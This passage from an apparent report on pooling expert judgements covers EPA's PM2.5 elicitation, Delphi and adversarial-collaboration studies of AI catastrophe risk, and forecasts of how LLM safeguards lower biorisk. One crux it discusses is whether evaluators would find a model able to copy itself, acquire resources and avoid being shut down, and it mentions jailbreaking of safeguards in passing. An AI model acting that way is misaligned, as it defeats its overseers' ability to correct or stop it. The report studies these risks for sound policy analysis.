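| J | 0.15 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| K | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 35% | No |
| L | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 99% | No |

The medians run from 0.4 to 2.0 per cent, a factor of five. But some of them assume that PM2.5 causes deaths, and the experts disagree about that too. K's median of 0.4 per cent applies only if the link is causal, and K gives that a 35 per cent chance. K's expected fall in mortality is therefore 0.35 × 0.40, or 0.14 per cent. The same calculation gives 1.98 per cent for E, so their expected falls differ by a factor of 14. K's overall median is zero, because K thinks there is probably no effect.

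EPA let each expert choose whether to include doubt about causation in the percentiles or state it separately. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) collects comments from six outside reviewers, who praised the study, though several were uneasy about this choice. One of them, Granger Morgan, a specialist in expert elicitation, was not sure that the experts had understood how to include the doubt in their percentiles. A's answers support this concern. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance of no effect should have a 5th percentile of zero, but A's is 0.29.

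Another reviewer, Douglas Crawford-Brown, suspected that some experts had taken the question to be whether particles cause deaths at some level, even a very high one. L, for one, was 99 per cent sure of a causal link above 10 µg/m³ but only 75 per cent sure below it. K also saw a 50 per cent chance of a threshold, a level below which particles kill nobody, and thought any threshold would be no higher than 10 µg/m³. This possibility doesn't change the benefit K expects from a cut from 12 to 11 µg/m³, but it could greatly reduce the benefit K expects where the air is already clean.

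The agreement among the other experts is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they relied mainly on the same two long-running studies of American adults. One used volunteers from the American Cancer Society, and the other followed residents of six cities. A mistake shared by those studies would affect nearly every row. Crawford-Brown also thought the experts' ranges were too narrow, since they were only slightly wider than the statistical margins of the original studies. He and a second reviewer, Warner North, wanted the panel to include people known to be sceptical of the link.

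### Twelve benefit estimates and one cost

In September 2006 EPA lowered its 24-hour limit on PM2.5 from 65 to 35 µg/m³ and left the annual limit at 15. For its regulatory impact analysis, published that autumn, EPA ran each expert's distribution through the same model of air quality, population and the value of preventing a death. The mean projected annual benefit in 2020 ranged from about $9 billion with the lowest expert's distribution to about $76 billion with the highest. EPA put the annual cost at about $5.4 billion.

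The comparison did not determine the standard, because the Clean Air Act does not allow EPA to consider cost when it sets these limits. It does show how much of an argument about experts can be irrelevant to a decision. If bᵢ is the mean benefit according to expert i, wᵢ is that expert's weight and c is the cost, the net benefit under a linear pool is

Σ wᵢbᵢ − c = Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − c)

When every bᵢ is larger than c, every term on the right is positive or zero, so the total is positive whatever the weights, even if all the weight goes to the lowest expert. Nobody has to decide whether K deserves a twelfth of the weight, or whether the panel should have had more toxicologists, unless a missing expert would have come out below 5.4 billion.

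Every expert's mean benefit exceeds the cost, but an expert can still doubt that the standard will prevent any deaths. K thinks it probably won't, but sees a 35 per cent chance that it will prevent many, which is enough to raise K's mean benefit above the cost. The experts did not estimate the cost, which would have had to be about two-thirds higher to equal the lowest mean benefit.

The result does not hold for every pool, either. Suppose a measure costs 1 billion dollars and two experts each give it a 50% chance of doing nothing. If it works, one expert puts the benefit at exactly 4 billion and the other at exactly 6 billion. Their mean benefits are 2 and 3 billion, so both favour the measure. But zero is the only benefit both consider possible, so a logarithmic pool gives it a probability of one, and the measure no longer appears worth its cost. Real distributions overlap more than these,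 and if they are lognormal, the logarithmic pool's mean always lies between the experts' means. But where experts give a separate probability to exactly "no effect", as K does, an analyst should check whether the result holds.

If the cost lies between the experts' estimates, the weights start to matter. At a cost of 20 billion dollars, the lowest expert in EPA's analysis would reject the standard and the highest would accept it. For a decision-maker torn between these two, the standard breaks even when the highest expert's weight is

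(20 − 9) / (76 − 9) = 16 per cent

The question is then whether the high estimate has at least a 16 per cent chance of being right, which is easier to judge than its exact probability.

### The argument against combining

In a pilot study with five experts, EPA had published an equally weighted combination of their answers alongside the individual ones. EPA asked the study's reviewers how to combine experts' functions of different forms, such as those with and without a threshold, but they did not agree on a method (EPA, 2004). One warned that combining them might produce a distribution that none of the experts would endorse.

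E and K illustrate that reviewer's point, because the average of their expected effects, a 1.06 per cent fall in mortality, is a value that both consider unlikely. K's 95th percentile is 0.70 per cent even if the link is causal, and E gives only about a 1-in-20 chance that the effect is below 1.0 per cent.

David Keith made a more general case in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996), drawing on interviews with climate scientists. He argued that analysts can reasonably average experts' estimates when the experts agree on how a system works and differ only about the size of a quantity. Experts with different causal models are in effect answering different questions, and the share who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct. Keith wanted analysts to work out first whether the disagreement affects the policy.

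This objection applies to EPA's panel. The consultants had chosen the experts to cover the range of respected opinion, so the panel was not a statistical sample. Ten of the twelve put the chance of a causal link at 90 per cent or more, but that count depends on who was invited and who accepted. Weighting the experts equally would have turned that count into a probability. EPA gave this as one of its reasons for not combining the answers. It had also ruled out seeking a consensus, because it thought one was unlikely and did not want one person to dominate the group.

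Morgan, who had reviewed the EPA study, argued in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014) that when experts disagree about the underlying science, an analyst should see what each view implies for the decision and show the decision-maker any disagreement that matters. In his 2006 review, he had asked EPA to put all twelve experts' distributions on one chart and explain the obvious differences between them. EPA's report had split them between two charts according to how each expert handled causation, which made them harder to compare.

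Separate results also show how each expert's reasons affect the policy's estimated benefit. K has doubts about causation and about effects at low concentrations. New evidence on either could sharply raise K's estimate of the benefit while hardly changing E's. K would also see more value in cleaning up a polluted city than a fairly clean one. An average coefficient for the whole country loses both pieces of information.

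### The argument for combining anyway

Clemen and Winkler answer that somebody still has to decide. An official who reads twelve benefit estimates and then approves or rejects a standard has given them weights, even if nobody wrote the weights down. Suppose the standard costs 20 billion dollars, and an official considering only the lowest and highest experts' views rejects it to maximize expected benefit. That official has treated the highest expert as having less than a 16 per cent chance of being right. If an analyst had proposed that weight openly, others could have challenged it. An official who sets it privately may be influenced by which expert writes best or which row comes first in the table.

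Keith's point about causal models is also weaker than it first appears. Experts may disagree about how particles affect the body, but they are all predicting the same quantity, the number of deaths. A linear pool can assign each causal model a probability of being true, as K already does when reasoning about causation. The pool's mean does not have to be a likely value, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5, which is not on any face. The objection does show that the models' probabilities need a better basis than the number of experts who favor each one.

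EPA's figures suggest that pooling would have done little harm here. In a simplified benefits analysis, EPA pooled the experts' estimates and found that no single expert changed the pooled effect by more than 8 per cent. The table allows a rough check. When the medians that left out the chance of causation are multiplied by it, the average fall in mortality across all the experts is about 1.05 per cent. The average is 1.13 per cent without Expert K and 0.96 per cent without Expert E.

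No expert on EPA's panel dominates the average as the fifth expert did in the earthquake example. The highest expected effect is less than twice the average, and a single low estimate, however extreme, can lower the average of twelve experts by at most about a twelfth. The average can therefore be stable even when the experts differ by a factor of 14, provided that the outlier is the lowest estimate.

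The two positions are easier to reconcile than their advocates suggest. An analyst can publish every expert's result, check whether they all lead to the same decision, and introduce weights only if they do not. One reviewer of the pilot suggested a similar approach, running each expert's judgements through the benefits model and then pooling the results. EPA's Science Advisory Board had also advised the agency to present the individual judgements first, then examine the reasons for disagreement, and only then consider formally combining them.

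### Choosing without a pool

Several decision rules use the experts' estimates without combining them. The results of these rules can differ as much as those of different pools, as an invented example shows. A government can do nothing, adopt a moderate standard that costs 5 billion dollars a year, or adopt a strict one that costs 15 billion. Expert P doubts that particles kill and puts the benefit at 1 billion under either standard. Q expects 4 billion from the moderate standard and 13 billion from the strict one, while R expects 30 billion and 53 billion. The table gives the benefit minus the cost, in billions of dollars.

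| | P | Q | R | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate standard | −4 | −1 | 25 | 6.7 |
| Strict standard | −14 | −2 | 38 | 7.3 |

Counting verdicts means asking how many experts think an option is worth its cost. Two of the three experts reject each standard, so the government does nothing. The method is easy to explain and a single wild estimate cannot dominate it, but it ignores the size of the gains and losses. P's and Q's expected losses from the moderate standard total 5 billion, while R expects a gain of 25 billion. The result also depends on who is on the panel, since adding two experts who agree with R would reverse it without any new evidence about particles.

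The worst-case rule selects the option whose worst result, across all the experts, is least bad. The worst result is 0 for doing nothing, −4 for the moderate standard and −14 for the strict one, so the government again does nothing, even though many people would expect a cautious rule to favour protection. This happens because the table measures every option relative to doing nothing, which therefore scores 0 under every expert's estimate.

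Suppose the government instead adds the cost of each standard to the harm that remains under it, and suppose the strict standard would eliminate all the harm. In R's view, doing nothing leaves 53 billion dollars of harm. The moderate standard costs 5 billion and leaves 23 billion of harm, a total of 28 billion. R's totals for these two options are the highest of any expert's. The strict standard's total is 15 billion whichever expert is right, because it costs 15 billion and leaves no harm. Under the worst-case rule, the government would now choose the strict standard, although the experts' estimates haven't changed. Anyone who proposes this rule should therefore say what the worst case is measured against.

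Minimax regret avoids that problem. An option's regret, according to one expert, is how far it falls short of the best option if that expert is right. If P is right, the moderate standard has a regret of 4, because doing nothing would have been better by 4. If R is right, its regret is 13, because the strict standard would have gained 38 instead of 25. Under this rule, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. That maximum is 38 for doing nothing, 13 for the moderate standard and 14 for the strict one, so the government chooses the moderate standard.

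Minimax regret suits decision-makers who fear a large mistake in either direction, but a new proposal can change which existing standard it selects, even if the proposal itself is not adopted. Suppose someone proposes a very strict standard, with net benefits of −24 for P, −20 for Q and 55 for R. If R is right, the best available result is now 55 instead of 38. The maximum regret rises to 30 for the moderate standard and 17 for the strict one, and is 24 for the new proposal, so the government switches from the moderate to the strict standard. Minimax regret also depends heavily on the most extreme experts, whether or not they are credible. Adding a hundred experts who agree with P would not change the answer as long as R stayed on the panel.

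The last method is to find the weights at which the decision changes. In the original example with three options, let R have weight w and let P and Q share the rest equally. The moderate standard beats doing nothing when

25w − 2.5(1 − w) > 0

which is true when w is above 9 per cent. The strict standard overtakes the moderate one at about 30 per cent. Equal weights give R 33 per cent, only just enough to favour the strict standard, so a government that relied on the equal-weight average would be making a close choice without knowing it. The same calculation works for an AI safeguard once the risk it removes has a value in money.

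With these thresholds, the decision-maker does not need an exact weight for R. He or she needs only to judge whether R's chance of being right is below 9 per cent, between 9 and 30 per cent, or higher, and to give reasons that others can examine. With twelve experts, the weight can be distributed in many more ways, so an analyst has to try several, for instance by grouping experts who share a causal model and varying each group's weight. EPA's analysis did not need this step because, with the cost at 5.4 billion dollars, no set of weights could have reversed the result.

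## Panels on AI risk: what discussion changes and what it does not

On EPA's panel, only one of the twelve scientists changed any percentiles after seeing the others' answers. Other studies give experts more time and more reason to revise their estimates, in the hope that discussion will clear up misunderstandings and spread evidence. Researchers have run three such studies of catastrophic risk from AI since 2022. In the study that tracked participants' changes of mind most closely, eight weeks of argument changed the combined estimate much less than switching to a different pool would have.

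### How Delphi and IDEA work

In a Delphi study the experts do not meet or talk directly. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and explains the answers.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, keeping or changing the earlier estimates.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3, usually only once or twice.
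5. The analyst takes the mean or median of the final answers.

Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful expert to sway the rest, but it also makes it harder for the experts to ask one another what they mean. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Hemming sets out the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*.

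1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The facilitator shows the experts how their estimates compare.
4. The experts discuss the differences, with the facilitator moderating.
5. Each expert gives a second estimate anonymously.
6. The analyst combines the second estimates with a mathematical rule.

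When the question asks for a probability, experts give a lower and an upper bound before their best estimate, so that the best estimate does not anchor the bounds.

IDEA deliberately avoids seeking agreement, according to Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Delphi studies originally sought it, but many no longer do. If a group tries to agree on one answer and fails, the analyst can combine the members' estimates with a mathematical rule, though the integrator in an earthquake study draws up the distribution by judgement instead. Most methods described as reaching a consensus therefore end in an average, and the analyst still has to choose which kind.

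### The separate effects of discussion and weights

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten answered 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish leader from prison by a certain date. Most participants who changed their estimates after discussion became more accurate. But no control group answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Participants who commented and shared more material also scored better, although keener participants may have been better forecasters anyway.

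Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, but those with narrow ranges were hardly more accurate than those with wide ones. Narrower ranges were not significantly linked to taking a more active part in the discussion. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became surer because they had seen other people's ranges. In a logarithmic pool, where surer experts have more influence, this added certainty could change the result without any gain in knowledge.

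The evidence on performance weights was weaker. The organisers put the best forecasters from earlier years in a separate group, which beat the other groups in 2013–14, though not by a statistically significant margin. Applying Cooke's weights within that group improved the results slightly more, but this gain was also not significant and was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. The group's members had already been chosen for their accuracy, so weighting them probably could add little. Discussion and weighting can be used together, but a panel on AI catastrophe has no outcomes with which to measure how much either has helped.

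### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and 80 experts. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biology questions with the institute, says participants first forecast alone, then joined teams to discuss their forecasts. Each team wrote down the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones. The organisers offered incentives for persuasive arguments.

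Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report the median forecasts for AI.

| By 2100, AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median was almost six times the other group's for catastrophe and eight times for extinction, and neither group persuaded the other much.

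Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, so analysts can compare the two groups' accuracy when deciding how much weight to give each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance to one of those outcomes, an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

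This favours the AI experts, but four questions that all depend on fast AI progress give less evidence than four independent ones would. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

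The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term estimates of risk. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore have had no consistent effect on the combined estimate of AI risk. Questions that resolve within three years may require a different skill from questions about 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument

One explanation for the lack of movement was that the two sides had not discussed AI for long enough. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about it. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned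 participant spent 31. In regular video calls, members of opposite groups had to summarise each other's views.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The medians differed by a factor of 250 at the start and still by a factor of 167 at the end. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common such disagreement is. But the figures can be used to compare the effect of discussion with the effect of the pooling rule.

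| Combined estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 22 forecasts | 14.5% | 12.1% |
| Median of all 22 forecasts | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, using the two groups' medians | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Discussion lowered the mean by about a sixth. Switching from the mean to the geometric mean of the two medians' odds would have lowered the estimate by seven-eighths, even if no one had changed their mind. The median of all 22 participants depends on only two of them, so it is not a neutral compromise. The groups were equal in size and their estimates did not overlap, so the median lies halfway between the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest estimate from the concerned group.

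Even the small shift was due in good part to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had become extinct after humans appeared.

The two sides could describe each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow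 the gap by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

A sceptic can expect their estimate to change only slightly on average. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance cannot consistently believe they have more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because that belief would already justify an estimate above 0.1 per cent today.

The groups differed more about the pace of change. The median probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The median probabilities of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30 per cent for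 sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned.

The disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The participants had different ideas of how the world works, so their disagreement is close to the kind for which David Keith thought analysts should not average estimates.

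Such limited changes in belief are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done so. About 34 per cent described a change in their beliefs, 24 per cent described none, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

### The 2026 study of 272 experts

The largest of the three studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. For each of 24 types of AI risk that they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. In later rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, read other experts' reasons, and could revise their own answers.

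For questions about who was vulnerable to a risk or responsible for it, the organisers defined consensus as at least 90 per cent of answers lying within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a majority on the median itself. They combined the estimates of harm by averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights (a linear pool), and did not apply the consensus test to them.

The experts' median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level, which covers 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. They disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, such as one causing more than a million deaths.

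Similar scores can hide that disagreement. Suppose one expert is certain that the harm will be substantial (level 3). Another gives a 25 per cent chance to negligible harm (level 1), 50 per cent to substantial harm and 25 per cent to catastrophe (level 5). Both average 3, but only the second thinks a catastrophe is possible. Each level stands for roughly a hundredfold increase in financial loss, so averaging the scores is much like averaging losses on a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme outcomes little influence.

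The same thing happened in the pooled results. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both had a mean severity of 3.49, but the pooled chance of catastrophe was 21.5 per cent for the first and 16.6 per cent for the second. The 95 per cent interval around the 21.5 per cent, from 16.9 to 26.4, shows how precisely the study estimated the panel's average. Individual experts could disagree far more widely, and a larger panel would narrow the interval even if its members disagreed just as much.

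The experts may also have been more worried than their field as a whole. Some volunteered for the study, and each rated only risks within their own expertise.

### When convergence is informative

Estimates that move closer together are good news if the experts have learned something. New evidence can bring estimates together, as the policy news did in 2023 and as a laboratory trial later seems to have done for a panel on biological risk. Correcting a misread question can too. Suppose expert C on the invented panel had estimated the effect of all a developer's safeguards instead of the classifier alone. C should lower the estimate once someone points this out, whatever A and B think.

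By contrast, if ten experts change their answers out of deference to one respected colleague who changed theirs, the panel appears to have eleven judgements in agreement but has gained no evidence. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take their peers' changes as a sign of new information, rather than that they would simply conform, but the study could not separate the two.

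Anchoring can also make answers look more settled than they are. In later rounds of the 2026 study, experts saw their earlier answers already filled in. This saved effort but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so experts had not necessarily reconsidered the answers that stayed the same.

Estimates can converge because experts drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. If C leaves the invented panel, the linear pool's mean falls by 85 per cent, as it did when C failed the seed questions. In the 2026 study, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. In the 2022 tournament, 14 experts on biological risk answered the first survey and only seven answered the last. Williams checked that the changes between the two surveys still held among participants who had completed both. Any panel that reports convergence should run the same check.

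### How convergence affects each pool

On the invented panel, A, B and C gave medians of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for the annual risk that a misuse classifier removes. Suppose the panel holds a discussion, after which A and C each move halfway to B on a logarithmic scale, to about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 3,200, and all three experts remain as sure as they were. The linear pool's mean falls by 60 per cent. The logarithmic pool's mean stays the same, because A's move up and C's move down cancel out.

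| After discussion | Linear pool, mean | Logarithmic pool, mean | Linear pool, chance of more than 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00099 | 0.00027 | 1.7% |
| A and C move halfway to B on a logarithmic scale | 0.00040 | 0.00027 | 0.24% |
| Each median moves halfway to the arithmetic average | 0.00099 | 0.00083 | 1.1% |
| A and C move halfway to B, and all three become less sure | 0.00099 | 0.00066 | 1.6% |

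In the second row, the linear pool's estimate of a very large benefit falls sevenfold. That fall is right if C moved because A showed that most attackers would switch to another model. But if A and C were only being agreeable, the safeguard's estimated value has dropped by more than half for no good reason.

In the third row, each expert moves halfway to the average of the experts' medians, 0.00037. This reverses the pattern, leaving the linear pool's mean unchanged and tripling the logarithmic pool's. A facilitator could therefore raise the logarithmic pool by showing the panel its arithmetic average, or lower the linear pool by showing the middle of a logarithmic chart.

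Learning that capable colleagues disagree might also make experts less sure of themselves. In the last row, each expert's 95th percentile rises from ten times the median to about 24 times, enough to restore the linear pool's original mean. An analyst who asks only for new medians after the discussion would miss this wider uncertainty. Participants in the study by Hanea and colleagues instead became more confident.

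### What the studies can tell us about safeguards

None of the three studies asked how much risk a particular safeguard removes. Williams explains that the 2022 tournament asked for forecasts that took everything into account, including the policies forecasters expected governments to adopt. One forecaster might give a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance because they think AI poses little danger even without safeguards. Another might give the same answer because they expect good safeguards to cut the risk from 10 per cent. These two forecasters would disagree by almost 10 percentage points about how much risk safeguards remove.

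The 2023 project also asked participants to estimate overall risk, but the reasons they gave show that policy affected some of their estimates. One concerned participant went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because efforts to coordinate or slow AI development seemed more likely to succeed.

Even if both sides agreed on how effective a safeguard was, they would value it differently. A measure that cut the remaining risk by a tenth would remove 2 percentage points on the median concerned participant's estimate and 0.012 on the median sceptic's. One sceptic argued that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. That is reasonable for a measure worth its cost on either estimate, but not for one worth its cost only on the higher estimate.

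The 2026 study came closer, because its experts gave a second set of estimates that assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Under that assumption, the pooled five-year chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, the annual chance falls from about 4.7 to 2.5 per cent, so the measures together remove a little over 2 percentage points a year.

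That subtraction is valid for averages because, if the same experts answer both questions, the difference between the averages equals the average of the experts' own differences. The same is not always true of medians. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1, 5 and 20 per cent without a safeguard, and at 1, 2 and 19 per cent with it. The median estimate falls by 3 percentage points, but the experts' own reductions are 0, 3 and 1 points, with a median of 1.

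The figure is still hard to apply to any real measure. The organisers kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have assumed a few voluntary tests and another strict licensing. The largest falls also tended to be in the risks that started highest, which had more room to fall. The organisers suggest a separate Delphi study on how well possible mitigations would work.

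## Biological misuse of language models: forecasts of what safeguards achieve

For its July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table shows how the specialists' median estimate changed under different assumptions about safeguards and AI's abilities.

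| Assumption | Specialists' median probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

### Two measures in one figure

In the last row, developers have to protect their most advanced models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and keep them private, because anyone who can download a model can strip out its safeguards. The major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures lower the median by 0.85 percentage points, which cancels nearly nine-tenths of the increase due to AI.

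The 0.85 points apply to the whole package, and AI developers control only part of it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think-tank paper for policymakers, treats model safeguards and oversight of DNA suppliers as separate choke points and argues that no single measure is enough.

The model safeguards' share of the 0.85-point fall depends on how they interact with screening. Suppose each measure would cut the risk by 43 per cent whether or not the other was in place. The first to be introduced would remove 0.54 points and the second 0.31, because less risk would be left. If screening would stop almost everyone the model safeguards stop, adding the safeguards would remove almost no further risk. But if an unprotected model could help people get round the screening, the screening would do little until the safeguards were in place, and adding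 them would remove most of the 0.85 points. An expert who estimates the effect of a classifier therefore needs to know what screening to assume.

The figure also applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus. If an expert gives that a 10 per cent chance, and thinks the package would remove 0.85 points a year in that case and nothing otherwise, the expected reduction is 0.085 points a year.

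Experts may also misjudge how much an assumption would change their minds. The median specialist expected a risk of 1.5 per cent if models matched the top team on the virology test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that models had already done so, although the median respondent had not expected it until after 2030. But when the institute later asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, their median was again 0.3 per cent. The two panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known about the test result or thought it important. Still, if people overstate how much a hypothetical test result would raise their forecasts, they may also overstate how much a hypothetical safeguard would lower them. The order of the second and third rows in the table is also odd, since guiding half of all non-experts through the work surely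 takes more ability than doing well on a test.

### What the medians leave out

If the 22 most worried of the 46 specialists had given answers ten times as high, the median would have stayed the same, but the mean could have risen almost tenfold. Readers therefore can't tell from the median whether a few specialists expect a catastrophe.

The difference between two medians can also mislead, as it could in the 2026 Delphi study. The table shows two invented panels of three experts, each with the biorisk study's medians of 1.25 and 0.4 per cent.

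| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both panels, no safeguards | 0.5% | 1.25% | 5% | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| First panel, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 1.83% |
| First panel, reduction in points | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Second panel, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Second panel, reduction in points | 0.1 | 1.15 | 4 | 1.15 | 1.75 |

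Two of the three experts on the first panel think the package achieves very little. The most worried expert on the second panel thinks the risk is large and that the package removes four-fifths of it. Comparing cost with expected benefit requires the mean reduction, which is four times as large on the second panel as on the first, even though both panels have the same medians of 1.25 and 0.4 per cent. An analyst can avoid this problem by calculating each expert's own reduction before combining the estimates, and by publishing the reductions.

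### A model and its eleven reviewers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, broke the risk into parts instead of estimating it in one step. His model covers epidemics that a single attacker or a very small group causes on purpose. For people at each of three levels of education, it starts with their number and multiplies it by

- the share who could do the laboratory work
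- the share who would get past the police and other obstacles
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

A sixth number, the deaths in such an epidemic, converts the probability into expected harm.

Righetti then asked what would happen if AI made two of these steps easier. In his main scenario, the share of science graduates in a trial who can make a virus as complex as influenza is ten percentage points higher with AI than without it, and AI also helps attackers plan. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows the annual probability of an epidemic, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

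| | Without the AI advance | With it, before any new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01 to 1) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3) |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01 to 1) | 0.6% (0.08 to 4.3) |

A safeguard that works by taking away AI's help cannot remove more risk than that help adds. On Righetti's central estimates the limit is about 0.85 points a year, and on the reviewers' it is about 0.5. (The first figure matches the effect of the package in the institute's study only by coincidence, since the two studies define the epidemic differently and Righetti leaves out laboratory accidents.)

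The model also shows why experts who agree about how well a classifier works can disagree about how much risk it removes. Righetti's baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If the only change were that 10 per cent of science graduates could do the laboratory work, the figure would stay below 10,000. If the only change were that one graduate in a million tried each year, it would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. An expert who thinks that helpful AI would also tempt more people to try will therefore estimate that the same safeguard removes much more risk.

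Righetti and the reviewers broadly agreed, but their estimates were not independent. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning, and he planned to revise the report in light of their comments. The reviewers could also change their answers after seeing a summary of one another's. Righetti acknowledges that a reviewer who has studied the evidence for several hours knows more than someone filling in a survey, but may also be anchored to the draft. He did choose specialists with differing published views, and the institute recommended the superforecasters without telling him what they thought. He also compared his baseline with the 0.3 per cent from the institute's survey. He says he did not know that figure when he made his estimate, although he is one of the study's thirteen authors.

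Righetti combined the reviewers' answers by taking the median of their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles separately. The resulting range reflects how unsure a typical reviewer is, but largely leaves out how much the reviewers disagree. On several of the model's inputs, some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. On one biological premise, the answers fell into two clusters, partly because the question confused some people, and Righetti gave the survey little weight there.

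To see how much difference this can make, suppose eleven reviewers give medians evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.06 to 6 per cent, and each allows for a factor of six either way.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that the risk exceeds 3.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each percentile | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 5% |
| Linear pool | 0.03% | 0.6% | 11.5% | 18% |

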